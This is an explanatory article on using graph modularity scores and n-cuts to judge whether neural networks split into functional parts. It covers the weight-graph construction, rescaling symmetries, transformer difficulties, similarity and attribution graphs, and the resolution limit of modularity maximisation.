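# Graph modularity scores as evidence that a neural network decomposes into functions

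## What a modularity score measures and what it is taken to show

Modularity is a score for how well a graph, a set of points with lines between some of them, divides into groups with many lines inside them and few between them. The physicists Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan introduced it in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks* to judge divisions of social and other networks whose true groups nobody knows in advance. Researchers have since applied it, and a related score called the n-cut, to the connections in artificial neural networks. The score measures only connections, so although it is natural to suspect that the groups in a neural network are working parts with separate jobs, showing that they are requires other evidence.

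### Neurons, weights and graphs

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many small units called neurons. A neuron receives a list of numbers, multiplies each by a separate factor called a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple fixed function to the total. The result is a single number, the neuron's activation, which goes on to other neurons. A weight far from zero, whether positive or negative, means that one neuron strongly affects another, and a weight of zero is equivalent to no connection.

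In the simplest design, the neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer holds the input (for example, the brightness of each pixel in an image), each later layer computes its activations from the layer before, and the last layer holds the output. The activations in layer $\ell$ are $h_\ell = \phi(W_\ell h_{\ell-1} + b_\ell)$, where $W_\ell$ is the matrix of weights leading into the layer, $b_\ell$ is the list of constants added, and $\phi$ is the activation function.

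No one sets a neural network's weights by hand. Training starts with random weights, runs the network on examples, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, many thousands of times. The result is a working network whose weights are a very long list of numbers. For *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers with four layers of 256 neurons between the input pixels and the output. These networks are tiny by modern standards, but each starts out with nearly 400,000 weights.

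A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. Edges may have strengths, and a node's degree is the total strength of the edges that touch it, or their number if each edge counts as one. A neural network's weight graph has a node for each neuron and an edge for each weight, with the weight's absolute value as the edge's strength. A partition puts every node into exactly one group, called a cluster. Even a small graph has a great many partitions, most of them poor, so community detection, the search for good partitions, needs a way to score them.

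### Working out Q

Counting the edges inside clusters will not do as a score. Put all the nodes into one big cluster and every edge lies inside it, which tells nobody anything. Newman and Girvan's remedy was to subtract the share of edges that would fall inside the clusters by chance. For a graph with $m$ edges, all of strength one, the modularity score of a partition is

$$Q=\sum_{c}\left(\frac{m_c}{m}-\left(\frac{d_c}{2m}\right)^2\right)$$

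where the sum runs over the clusters, $m_c$ is the number of edges inside cluster $c$, and $d_c$ is the sum of the degrees of its nodes. The squared term is the chance part. Each edge has two ends, so the graph has $2m$ ends, and a share $d_c/2m$ of them sits on nodes in $c$. If someone cut every edge in half and rejoined the ends at random, both ends of an edge would land in $c$ with a probability of about that share squared.

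Take six nodes, A to F. A, B and C form a triangle, D, E and F form another, and a single edge joins C to D. That makes 7 edges and 14 ends. Each triangle has 3 edges inside it, and its degrees add up to 2 + 2 + 3 = 7. With the triangles as the two clusters,

$$Q = 2\left(\frac{3}{7}-\left(\frac{7}{14}\right)^2\right)=\frac{6}{7}-\frac{1}{2}\approx 0.357$$

Six sevenths of the edges lie inside clusters, compared with the half expected by chance, so the score is 0.357. The score cannot be much higher with only two clusters. *Dynamics of Specialization in Neural Modules under Resource Constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2021) gives the maximum for $g$ equally sized groups as $1-1/g$, which is 0.5 for two groups. The score approaches 1 only when there are many clusters and almost no edges between them.

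A weight graph needs the version for edges of unequal strength, which *Declining Modularity of Intellectual Bases During the Emergence of Research Areas* (2026) writes as a sum over pairs of nodes:

$$Q=\sum_{c_i=c_j}\left(\frac{w_{ij}}{2W}-\frac{k_i}{2W}\cdot\frac{k_j}{2W}\right)$$

Here $c_i$ is the cluster of node $i$, $k_i$ is its degree, $w_{ij}$ is the strength of its edge to node $j$, and $W$ is the total edge strength. The sum covers only nodes in the same cluster, and it counts each pair in both orders and each node once with itself. The formula still subtracts the expected value from the observed one. The expected value comes from a random graph called the null model, which in this formula keeps every node's degree and randomizes everything else.

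Q is a property of a partition, and the modularity of a graph usually means the highest Q found over all its partitions. Newman and Girvan reported that networks with strong groups typically score between about 0.3 and 0.7. One of their test cases was a university karate club of 34 people that split in two after a quarrel over fees. Using only the friendships between members, their method found a two-way split with a Q of about 0.4 that put all but one member on the side he or she really joined. A partition with a good score can therefore match a real division, which Newman and Girvan could check here because the club had in fact split.

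### The n-cut

Filan and colleagues used the n-cut (normalised cut). Each cluster contributes the total strength of the edges leaving it divided by the sum of its nodes' degrees, and the n-cut is the sum of these ratios over all $k$ clusters. Low values mean well-separated clusters, whereas high values do for Q.

The n-cut divided by $k$ is also a probability, which makes the numbers easier to judge. It is the chance that a randomly picked edge leads out of its cluster. We first pick one of the $k$ clusters with equal chance, then one of the edge ends attached to its nodes, with chance proportional to the edge's strength. In the two triangles, each cluster has 7 edge ends and one of them leads out, so the n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7 ≈ 0.286 and the chance is 1/7.

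| Partition of the six nodes | Q | n-cut | n-cut ÷ k |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC and DEF | 0.357 | 0.286 | 0.143 |
| AB and CDEF | 0.122 | 0.700 | 0.350 |
| All six in one cluster | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Six clusters of one node | −0.173 | 6 | 1 |

The third row shows a practical difference between the two scores. The n-cut is lowest when everything is in one cluster, which is a useless partition, so anyone who uses the n-cut has to fix the number of clusters $k$ beforehand (Filan and colleagues mostly used 12) and compare only values with the same $k$. Q is highest for the two triangles even when $k$ is not fixed. The scores are otherwise closely related. If all $k$ clusters have the same total degree, then $Q = 1 - 1/k - \text{n-cut}/k$, which for the triangles gives 1 − 0.5 − 0.143 = 0.357, the same value as before.

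### Structure and function

Both scores measure structural modularity, the degree to which connections are dense within groups and sparse between them. A functional decomposition instead divides a network into parts that each carry out a distinct subtask and can be disrupted separately. Béna and Goodman make much the same distinction and add that functional modules "may or may not be the same as structural modules".

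Neither formula refers to a task. The weight graph contains no inputs, activations or answers, and two networks whose weights have the same sizes but different signs have the same graph and the same Q, even if they compute quite different things. Any link between a high score and a functional decomposition therefore depends on how trained networks tend to turn out, which only experiments can establish.

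The hope that clusters in a network's graph correspond to separate functions is older than its use on artificial networks. Newman's *Modularity and community structure in networks* suggested that tight groups in a metabolic network could be evidence that different groups of nodes perform different functions with some independence. *Modularity maximization as a flexible and generic framework* (Zamani Esfahlani, Jo and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar hypothesis that neuroscientists hold about brains. The term "functional network" can mislead here, because in brain research it means a network whose edges stand for correlated activity between regions. Clusters in such a network are still clusters in a graph, and regions that are active together need not share a subtask.

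A network can also have separable functions without matching clusters of neurons. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves at each time step, on eleven cognitive tasks. They chose two tasks with nothing in common, responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. They then looked for parts of the network that they could switch off to impair one task but not the other, and scored the separation with an index. Groups of neurons scored 0.59 in networks that used the softplus activation function, but 0.00 in networks that used tanh, which flattens out at both ends. When the parts could instead be directions in activation space, each spread over many neurons, the same tanh networks scored 0.37 to 0.47. A partition of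 a weight graph assigns whole neurons to clusters, so it could not have contained these parts, and a low Q would not have been evidence against them.

### Three strengths of functional claim

Researchers usually test a claim about function by ablation, which means switching off part of a network, for instance by setting its activations or weights to zero, and measuring what the network can no longer do. Researchers who say that a cluster "has a function" may mean any of three things, which require different tests.

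The weakest claim is that the cluster matters to performance. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) call this importance in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, and measure it by how much performance drops when they ablate the cluster's neurons in one layer. Since removing almost any large set of neurons does some harm, they compare each set with random sets of the same size from the same layer. Importance alone does not show what the cluster does, or even that it is specialised, because a cluster that every subtask depends on would also be important.

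A stronger claim is that the cluster matters to one subtask and not to others. One ablation is not enough to support this, because if it ruins subtask A and spares subtask B, A may just be more fragile, so that any damage would have harmed it first. Neuropsychologists faced this problem with brain injuries and addressed it by looking for a double dissociation, in which damage to one part harms A but not B, and damage to another part does the reverse. A difference in fragility cannot easily produce both results.

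The strongest of the three claims is that the cluster can do its subtask without the rest of the network. The test is to keep the cluster, remove everything else and check whether the cluster still does the subtask. Passing this test does not guarantee passing the others, because a network may contain two copies of the same machinery, each able to do the subtask, so that removing either one alone has no effect.

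An experiment by Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, shows what it looks like when a network passes both of the harder tests. They trained a network to do two additions, a + b and c + d, each modulo 100, so that a blind guess is right 1% of the time. With the weights frozen, they searched for the smallest set of weights that could still do one of the sums, and then tried the network with only that set and with everything except that set. These are the average accuracies for a plain layered network:

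| Weights left in place | a + b | c + d |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Only the set for a + b | 100% | 1% |
| All but the set for a + b | 20% | 94% |
| Only the set for c + d | 1% | 100% |
| All but the set for c + d | 92% | 21% |

The third and fifth rows form a double dissociation, and the second and fourth show that each set can work alone. (Csordás and colleagues were somewhat disappointed that the network had learned addition twice instead of reusing it.) But they found these sets by looking for the function directly, one weight at a time, without using a graph or clustering score. They chose this method because they thought earlier work that clustered connections had left it unclear whether the clusters amounted to a functional decomposition.

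Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, also ask for both kinds of evidence. Their image networks had to find the odd one out among four pictures, using a rule that required one shape to be inside another and the two to be in contact. A part counts as modular only if it is more accurate on "inside" than on "contact" when it runs alone, and if removing it reduces accuracy more on "inside" than on "contact". The study often found such parts, though most networks did not separate the two conditions perfectly.

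Ablation tests function much more directly than counting edges does, but it has weaknesses. Béna and Goodman cite neuroscience research that found single-lesion studies, including those that show double dissociations, can mislead about causes.

### Why researchers want the inference to hold

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how a trained network produces its behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes its main procedure as breaking the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposals. The first step is hard because many individual neurons, the obvious parts, respond to several unrelated things, and whole layers are too coarse.

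If clusters in the weight graph were functional parts, that first step would become a routine calculation. Filan and colleagues give this as a motive, since an analyst can study a modular system one module at a time and combine the findings into an account of the whole. Software engineers rely on the same property when they check or repair one component without rereading the entire program, though their components have agreed interfaces, which clusters of neurons lack. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2026) also makes the comparison with software, but cautions that splitting a network along structural lines gives only limited guarantees about its behaviour.

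Weight graphs are also attractive because they can be built from the weights alone, without running the network on any data. Methods that study activations can miss a part of the network that none of the chosen inputs activates, but a weight graph still includes that part's weights.

*Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) is a recent example of this inference. It studies recurrent networks with separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons, trained to pick the stronger of two noisy signals. These networks scored higher on a signed version of modularity than the alternatives, and the paper concludes that the separation favours "modular and interpretable circuit motifs". It also sorts the neurons by the signal they prefer and finds mostly excitation within the groups and mostly inhibition between them, which is some evidence about function. However,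 a preference is a correlation and does not establish what the network would lose without the group.

### The steps of the inference

Spelled out, the argument from a high score to separate functions has five steps, and it can break at any of them.

1. The weight graph has to keep the features of the network that matter for function. It discards the signs of the weights, among other things, and it takes for granted that neurons are the right units.
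2. The score has to be high, which means searching through partitions for a good one. No practical method can promise to find the best.
3. The score has to beat a suitable baseline. Newman and Girvan noted that their algorithms always return some division, even of a random network, and *Quality functions in community detection* (2007) warns that the best Q in a random graph can be very high. Filan and colleagues therefore compared trained networks with shuffled copies of themselves.
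4. The partition has to be the right one, and a high Q does not settle that. Large graphs tend to have many dissimilar partitions with nearly the same score. Even for the karate club, one of Newman and Girvan's algorithms gave a higher Q to a four-way split than to the two-way split that actually took place.
5. The clusters have to carry out separate subtasks. Only intervention can test this directly, and the answer can be no even when the first four steps hold: Béna and Goodman built networks out of two sharply separated modules and found cases where both modules worked on both subtasks.

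## How a network is turned into a graph, and what is lost

Turning a neural network into a graph requires choosing the nodes, the edges and a rule for the strength of each edge, so the modularity score depends on those choices as well as on the network. The usual method, which Filan and colleagues followed, is easy to apply but discards a lot of information. With this method, anyone can also raise or lower the score of the most common kind of network without changing what the network computes.

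### The standard construction

In the weight graph of a plain layered network, the input pixels and the outputs are nodes too. If we list the nodes layer by layer, the edge strengths fill a square table, the adjacency matrix. With a single hidden layer (a layer between input and output) it is

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&|W_1|^{\top}&0\\|W_1|&0&|W_2|^{\top}\\0&|W_2|&0\end{pmatrix}$$

where $|W_1|$ holds the absolute values of the weights into the hidden layer and $|W_2|$ those of the weights into the outputs. Each weight appears twice, once on either side of the diagonal, because the edges have no direction. The blocks of zeros mean that neurons in the same layer never share an edge. Two of them belong together only if they have strong edges to the same neurons in the layers next to theirs.

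Filan and colleagues trained many of their networks on MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. The graph of such a network has 784 input nodes, 1,024 hidden nodes and 10 output nodes. They often pruned the network by setting 90% of its weights to zero during further training, which leaves about 40,000 edges. Some neurons lose all their connections this way, and the graph omits them.

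Convolutional networks, a design for images, take more decisions. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights across the image, and the output of one filter at all positions is a channel, which might, for example, map where the vertical edges are. Filan and colleagues make each channel a node. Between every channel in one layer and every channel in the next lies a separate grid, often of 3 × 3 weights, so they need one number to stand for nine. They use the L1 norm, the sum of the nine absolute values. (They also tried the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares, and got much the same results.)

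This reduces the 36,864 weights between two layers of 64 channels to 4,096 edges and loses the pattern inside each grid. A grid with 1/9 in every position blurs the image, while a grid with 1/2 on its left and −1/2 on its right detects vertical edges in the image, yet both have an L1 norm of 1. The graph also leaves out the input layer and the final fully connected layers, which turn the channels into the network's output.

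Batch normalisation, a step that many convolutional networks insert between layers, requires a further correction. It subtracts each channel's average, divides by the channel's standard deviation $\sigma$, multiplies by a learned factor $\gamma$ and adds a learned constant. Filan and colleagues therefore multiply the weights into a channel by $\gamma/\sigma$. Without this correction the edge strengths would mean very little, because doubling every weight into a channel would change them without affecting the rest of the network. The correction keeps them the same, because $\sigma$ doubles along with the weights.

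### What the graph leaves out

The graph omits the signs of the weights, the directions of the connections, the biases (the constants that neurons add), the activation functions, and any information about the inputs the network will receive.

Losing the signs of the weights causes the most obvious problem. Most of the networks in this literature use the activation function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose that an input $x$ feeds two hidden neurons with a weight of 1 each, so both have activation $\text{ReLU}(x)$, and that they feed an output $y$ with weights of 5 and −5. The two contributions cancel, so $y$ is always zero. In the weight graph, however, $y$ has two edges of strength 5, the strongest in the graph, and a good partition will tend to put all these nodes together. The signed version of modularity from the study of excitatory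 and inhibitory neurons includes the minus sign, but it still counts edges one at a time, so it cannot show that two paths cancel.

Biases, activation functions and inputs all help determine whether a connection ever carries a signal. A neuron that computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-3)$ from inputs between 0 and 1 always outputs zero, but the graph counts its edges in full. The corner pixels of MNIST images are always black, so their weights are multiplied by zero and receive no gradient from the training examples. Unless regularization shrinks these weights or pruning removes them, they keep their random starting values, and the graph treats them like any others.

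*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) points out that the same weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. The graph loses these differences because it gives each weight's edge a single strength.

Amer and Maul (2019) note in *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* that neural networks are directed graphs, but that most researchers treat them as undirected for simplicity and tractability. In an undirected graph, two neurons that receive input from the same source look the same as two neurons that send output to the same target.

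How much this matters depends on how often trained networks contain such cases. Large weights that cancel exactly are probably rare, because they don't reduce the error and any penalty on large weights would shrink them.

### Rescaling a neuron changes the score

For any positive number $a$, $\text{ReLU}(az)=a\,\text{ReLU}(z)$. Multiply a hidden neuron's incoming weights and its bias by $a$, and its activation becomes $a$ times as large. Divide its outgoing weights by $a$, and the next layer receives exactly what it received before:

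$$\frac{w_{\text{out}}}{a}\,\text{ReLU}\big(a\,(w_{\text{in}}\cdot h+b)\big)=w_{\text{out}}\,\text{ReLU}(w_{\text{in}}\cdot h+b)$$

Each hidden neuron can have its own factor $a$, so a network with 1,024 hidden neurons belongs to a family with 1,024 freely adjustable factors. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) calls such a family a scale orbit. All its members compute the same function, but their weight graphs differ, and their modularity scores can be very different.

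A network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons and two outputs shows this. Input $x_1$ feeds hidden neuron $h_1$, input $x_2$ feeds $h_2$, and each hidden neuron feeds both outputs, $y_1$ and $y_2$. Every connection has a weight of 1 and there are no biases, so both outputs equal $\text{ReLU}(x_1)+\text{ReLU}(x_2)$. Because each output depends on both hidden neurons, the network doesn't divide into one half that handles $y_1$ and another that handles $y_2$.

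Now take the partition {x₁, h₁, y₁} and {x₂, h₂, y₂}. Four of the six edges lie inside clusters, and each cluster has half the total degree, so $Q = 4/6-1/2 = 0.167$. If we rescale both hidden neurons by $a$, the two edges from the inputs have strength $a$ and the four edges to the outputs have strength $1/a$, which gives

$$Q=\frac{2a+2/a}{2a+4/a}-\frac12=\frac{a^2}{2(a^2+2)}$$

| $a$ | Input edges | Output edges | Share of strength inside clusters | Q |
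|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.502 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.167 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.990 | 0.490 |

All three rows describe the same function. By choosing $a$, we can give this partition any score between 0 and 0.5, the maximum for two clusters. The n-cut has the same problem, falling from 0.667 to 0.020 as $a$ goes from 1 to 10.

The high score partly reflects real structure in the network, since the hidden layer keeps the two inputs separate and they mix only at the outputs. Rescaling changes how heavily the graph counts each of these two facts, and the network's behaviour does not determine which weighting is right.

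The problem remains in networks with batch normalisation. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey, lists them among the networks that have a scaling symmetry. The $\gamma/\sigma$ correction cancels any rescaling of the raw weights, but one can still multiply a channel's $\gamma$ and its added constant by $a$ and divide the outgoing weights by $a$.

A factor of 10 at every hidden neuron is extreme, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce it. *Path-SGD* (2015) calls a network balanced if the incoming weights of its different units have roughly the same norm. Standard methods for choosing starting weights give balanced networks, and *Path-SGD* found that training on MNIST worked far better from a balanced start than from an unbalanced one. But training does not force neurons towards one natural scale. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) describes analyses in which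 the symmetry keeps certain quantities constant during training, so a neuron's final scale may partly reflect its starting scale.

### Normalising the weights

Filan and colleagues knew about the symmetry and wrote a procedure to deal with it. It goes through the hidden layers from first to last and treats each neuron as follows:

1. Put the neuron's incoming weights and its bias into one list $v$, and compute the list's length $x=\sqrt{\sum_j v_j^2}$.
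2. If $x$ is not zero, multiply the incoming weights and the bias by $\sqrt2/x$.
3. Multiply the outgoing weights by $x/\sqrt2$.

Afterwards, the incoming weights and bias of each hidden neuron together have a norm of $\sqrt2$, unless they were all zero. The order matters because step 3 changes the next layer's incoming weights, which the procedure has not reached yet. The value $\sqrt2$ was chosen to keep the benefits of He initialisation, a common method for setting the starting weights of ReLU networks.

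They needed the procedure for an experiment in which they trained small networks with an extra penalty that favoured clusterable weights. Clustering is easier when many weights are close to zero, so training could have reduced the penalty just by rescaling neurons, which, they write, would not make the network "any more modular in any real sense". To prevent this, they normalised the weights after every training step. They describe the procedure only for these runs. For their other networks, including the large image classifiers trained by other researchers, they built the graph from the trained weights, corrected only for batch normalisation.

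In the six-node example, normalisation gives $a = \sqrt2$ and $Q = 0.25$ for every rescaled copy of the network. Two networks that differ only in scale now have the same graph, so nobody can improve a score by rescaling.

The score of 0.25 still depends on a convention. The same network would score 0.167 if the procedure used a norm of 1, and 0.409 if it used a norm of 3. The procedure could just as well fix the outgoing weights instead of the incoming ones. A normalised score is therefore useful for comparing networks treated the same way, but it is not an absolute measure of how separate the clusters are. Normalisation also does not correct for lost signs, inactive neurons or unused inputs.

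Normalising an ordinary trained network and measuring how much its n-cut changes would be easy, but Filan and colleagues do not report doing this. Until someone does, it is hard to know how much of a published score is due to scale.

Another option is to use a quantity that rescaling cannot change. The survey of symmetries describes one, the product of the weights along a path from an input to an output, in which the factors $a$ and $1/a$ cancel. In the example, all four paths have a product of 1 for every $a$. If a graph joined inputs directly to outputs with these products as edge weights, the partition into {x₁, y₁} and {x₂, y₂} would have a Q of exactly 0, which seems right, since both outputs depend equally on both inputs. But this graph would leave out the hidden neurons, which are what researchers want to cluster.

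### Why transformers have no obvious weight graph

The standard method assumes that weights directly connect the neurons in one layer to those in the next. Some image networks break this assumption with skip connections, which send a layer's output to several later layers. Hod and colleagues handle these by counting each use of a neuron as a separate neuron. Skip connections are standard in transformers, the design behind today's large language models.

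A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this list the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream through one matrix of weights, performs a computation, and adds the result back through another matrix. Layers communicate only through the stream, so a neuron's weights connect it to the stream and not directly to other neurons.

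We could make each position in the list a node, but the graph would then depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. Elhage and colleagues point out that the stream has no privileged basis, so we can rotate it, together with all the matrices that read from it and write to it, without changing the model's behavior. Suppose that neuron $u_1$ writes to the first position, where neuron $v_1$ reads it, and that $u_2$ writes to the second position, where $v_2$ reads it. The graph consists of two separate chains and has a Q of 0.5. If we rotate the stream by 45 degrees, each of the four neurons has an edge of strength 0.71 to both positions. Each $v$ still receives the same input, but no partition of the graph scores above zero. We can agree on a standard scale for ReLU neurons, but the stream has no equally natural choice of axes.

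A graph that leaves out the residual stream doesn't depend on how the stream is rotated. Elhage and colleagues multiply the matrix through which one layer writes to the stream by the matrix through which a later layer reads from it, $W_{\text{in}}^{(2)}W_{\text{out}}^{(1)}$, and call the entries of the product virtual weights. Any rotation of the stream cancels in this product. But virtual weights link every pair of layers, and a model with 50 layers has 1,225 pairs. They also leave out what the layers in between do to the stream. Elhage and colleagues found hints that some neurons and attention heads delete information from it. If so, a large virtual weight might connect a neuron to a later layer that never receives its output.

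Attention causes a separate difficulty. Attention layers move information between tokens, and they work out from the text itself which tokens to move it between. For one attention head (one of several units that work in parallel in such a layer), the result at token $i$ is

$$r_i=\sum_j P_{ij}\,W_OW_V\,x_j,\qquad P=\text{softmax}\!\left(x^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_K\,x\right)$$

where $x_j$ is the stream at token $j$, the $W$s are weight matrices, and softmax turns scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The weights in $W_O$ and $W_V$ determine what the head moves. The share $P_{ij}$ determines whether any of it gets from token $j$ to token $i$, and it changes with every text. A fixed edge could at best show that a connection is available. The weights in $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are harder still to draw as edges, because they control other connections and carry no content themselves.

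Ordinary language models have no usable weight graph, but a transformer can be trained to have one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix after every training step and set the others to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. The nodes of the graph are individual neurons, attention channels, and reads from and writes to single channels of the residual stream, and the edges are the nonzero weights. Sparsity also resolves the question about rotation, since a rotated copy of the network would have nonzero weights nearly everywhere. One circuit in these models, which chooses between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string in Python code, has only 12 nodes and 9 edges. The attention shares still depend on the text, and Gao and colleagues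 consider such models extremely inefficient to train and unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

### Edges that are not weights

An edge can also represent how neurons behave when the network runs. *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (2025) sorts earlier work into structural clustering, which uses the weights, and functional clustering, which uses correlations between activations. "Functional" is too strong a word for clusters based on correlations, as it is for the "functional networks" of brain research.

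Hod and colleagues built both weight graphs and correlation graphs for the same networks. In a correlation graph, the strength of an edge is the squared Spearman correlation between two neurons' activations, taken before the ReLU, across a set of images. Spearman correlation compares rankings, so it is high if the images that activate one neuron most also activate the other most. Multiplying a neuron's activations by a positive number doesn't change their ranking, so it doesn't affect these edges. Squaring still discards the sign. Any two neurons can have an edge, even in the same layer or in layers far apart, so the graph is much denser than a weight graph. Unlike a weight, which connects a sender to a receiver, a correlation connects two neurons that respond alike, whether or not either affects the other. Hod and colleagues found no clear difference between the two kinds of graph in how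 well their clusters did on tests of importance and coherence.

Correlation is only one notion of similarity. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, compared four, two of which look upstream at what drives a neuron and two downstream at what the neuron affects. They used each in a raw version and in a normalised one,

$$\hat S_{ij}=\frac{S_{ij}}{\sqrt{S_{ii}S_{jj}}}$$

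which, like ranking, makes the scale of a ReLU neuron irrelevant. The last column of the table gives the normalised similarity of $h_1$ and $h_2$ in the six-node example, assuming that the two inputs vary independently.

| Measure | What makes two neurons similar | Direction | $h_1$ and $h_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance | Their activations vary together across inputs | Upstream | 0 |
| Input sensitivity | The same small changes to the input affect both | Upstream | 0 |
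| Output sensitivity | Small changes to either affect the outputs in the same way | Downstream | 1 |
| Loss Hessian | The effect of one on the error depends on the activation of the other | Downstream | 1 |

The two hidden neurons share no inputs, but their effects are interchangeable. Clustering by inputs would therefore separate them, while clustering by effects would group them together.

The same split appears in trained networks. Lange and colleagues trained 270 small networks on MNIST, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and kept the 249 that reached 80% accuracy. Within each layer, they searched for the partition with the highest Q under each of the eight versions. The upstream measures mostly produced similar groupings of neurons, as did the downstream measures, but the two families' groupings had little in common. Much of the similarity among the downstream groupings was already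 present in untrained networks, so it cannot be a sign of learned functions.

Lange and colleagues also found that a high Q on a similarity graph can reflect redundant neurons. They had expected dropout, a training method that switches off random neurons at each step, to spread functions across many neurons and lower Q. Instead, it raised Q more than anything else they tried, while the number of clusters hardly changed. They concluded that dropout makes neurons into near-copies of one another, perhaps so that the network can still work when one is lost. They also doubt whether the usual null model suits similarity graphs. It takes the product of two neurons' average similarities as the level expected by chance, which makes sense for edges placed at random but has no obvious justification for similarities.

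Attribution comes closest to measuring what one part of a network does to another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, draw a separate graph for each text given to a language model. Most of the nodes are features, patterns of activity that a second, specially trained model extracts to stand in for the neurons. The strength of the edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

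the activation of $s$ on this text multiplied by the virtual weight between the two. An unused connection therefore has a strength of zero, however large its weight. The edges keep their signs and directions, and those leading into a feature add up to its total input, so contributions that cancel do cancel in the sum.

Ameisen and colleagues checked the graphs by ablating features and measuring the change in others. The influence strengths computed from the graph had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. This is direct causal evidence, which a weight graph does not come with. However, the method describes the stand-in model, which may work differently from the original. It also holds the attention shares fixed, so it tracks what information moved between tokens but not why. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) have since added explanations of attention to these graphs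 in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

An attribution graph also covers only one text. Ameisen and colleagues tried using only the virtual weights, which apply to all texts, but found them harder to interpret because of interference, meaning large weights between features that seldom affect each other in practice. To find clusters that hold for the whole model, a researcher would have to combine attribution graphs from many texts, and would again have to drop the signs and directions to use the ordinary formula for Q.

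## Why the best-scoring partition may not be the right one

Once researchers have a graph, they search for the partition with the highest Q and treat its clusters as the network's candidate parts. Those clusters may be wrong even if the graph is good. The best partition can merge plainly distinct groups, a problem called the resolution limit. A huge number of other partitions also tend to score almost as well but divide the nodes differently, a problem called degeneracy.

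### When merging two clusters raises Q

Take two clusters, $a$ and $b$, with $e_{ab}$ edges between them. If we merge them, those edges become internal, which adds $e_{ab}/m$ to Q. The chance part grows too, because the square of a sum is larger than the sum of the squares, here by $2(d_a/2m)(d_b/2m)$. The net change is

$$\Delta Q=\frac{e_{ab}}{m}-\frac{d_a d_b}{2m^2}$$

which is positive whenever

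$$e_{ab}>\frac{d_a d_b}{2m}$$

The right-hand side is the expected number of edges between the two clusters under the null model, so merging them raises Q whenever they have more edges between them than that. The condition comes from Fortunato and Barthélemy's *Resolution limit in community detection*, and this short form of it comes from Good, de Montjoye and Clauset's *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* (2009). Whether merging raises Q depends on the size of the whole graph but not on how the edges inside each cluster are arranged. The expected number falls as $m$ grows, so in a large enough graph a single edge between two clusters is enough for merging them to raise Q.

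Fortunato and Barthélemy's example is a ring of cliques. A clique is a set of nodes in which every pair shares an edge, so it is as clear a cluster as a graph can contain. Each clique here has five nodes and 10 internal edges, and a single edge joins it to the next clique in the ring, so the degrees of its nodes sum to 22. With $n$ cliques, the graph has $11n$ edges, and the expected number of edges between two neighbouring cliques is $22^2/(22n)=22/n$.

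| Cliques in the ring | Expected edges between neighbours | Q, one clique per cluster | Q, cliques in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.20 | 0.809 | 0.755 |
| 20 | 1.10 | 0.859 | 0.855 |
| 30 | 0.73 | 0.876 | 0.888 |
| 60 | 0.37 | 0.892 | 0.921 |

With 30 cliques, each merger of two neighbours adds 0.0008 to Q, and fifteen mergers raise it from 0.876 to 0.888, so the wrong partition now scores higher. The cliques are the same in every row and only the ring is longer, so whether maximizing Q puts two neighbours in one cluster depends on how many other cliques the ring contains. The formula that Good and colleagues give for larger mergers implies that groups of three score higher than pairs once there are more than 66 cliques, and that groups of four score higher than groups of three above 132.

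The same condition gives a minimum cluster size. Suppose one edge joins two clusters, and each cluster has $l$ internal edges and one edge to the rest of the graph. Each has a total degree of $2l+2$, so merging them raises Q if $(2l+2)^2<2m$, or $l<\sqrt{m/2}-1$. Fortunato and Barthélemy round this to $\sqrt{m/2}$.

### What can disappear from a weight graph

The image classifiers of Filan and colleagues have four layers of 256 neurons and, after pruning, about 40,000 edges. If every edge has weight 1, the resolution limit is $\sqrt{20{,}000}$, or about 140 internal edges. A cluster of 11 neurons in one layer, each connected to the same 11 neurons in the next, is as dense as a layered network allows. It has only 121 edges, so maximising modularity could merge it into a neighbouring cluster. A functional part might well be smaller still. The quotation-mark circuit that Gao and colleagues found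 in a sparse transformer had 9 edges.

The figure of 140 applies to clusters with hardly any edges between them. Clusters that share more edges can merge at larger sizes. In the most extreme case, the limit is a quarter of all the edges in the graph, although clusters that share so many edges barely count as clusters. Fortunato and Barthélemy warn that any cluster with fewer than about $\sqrt{2m}$ internal edges, here 280, may be an arbitrary combination of smaller ones.

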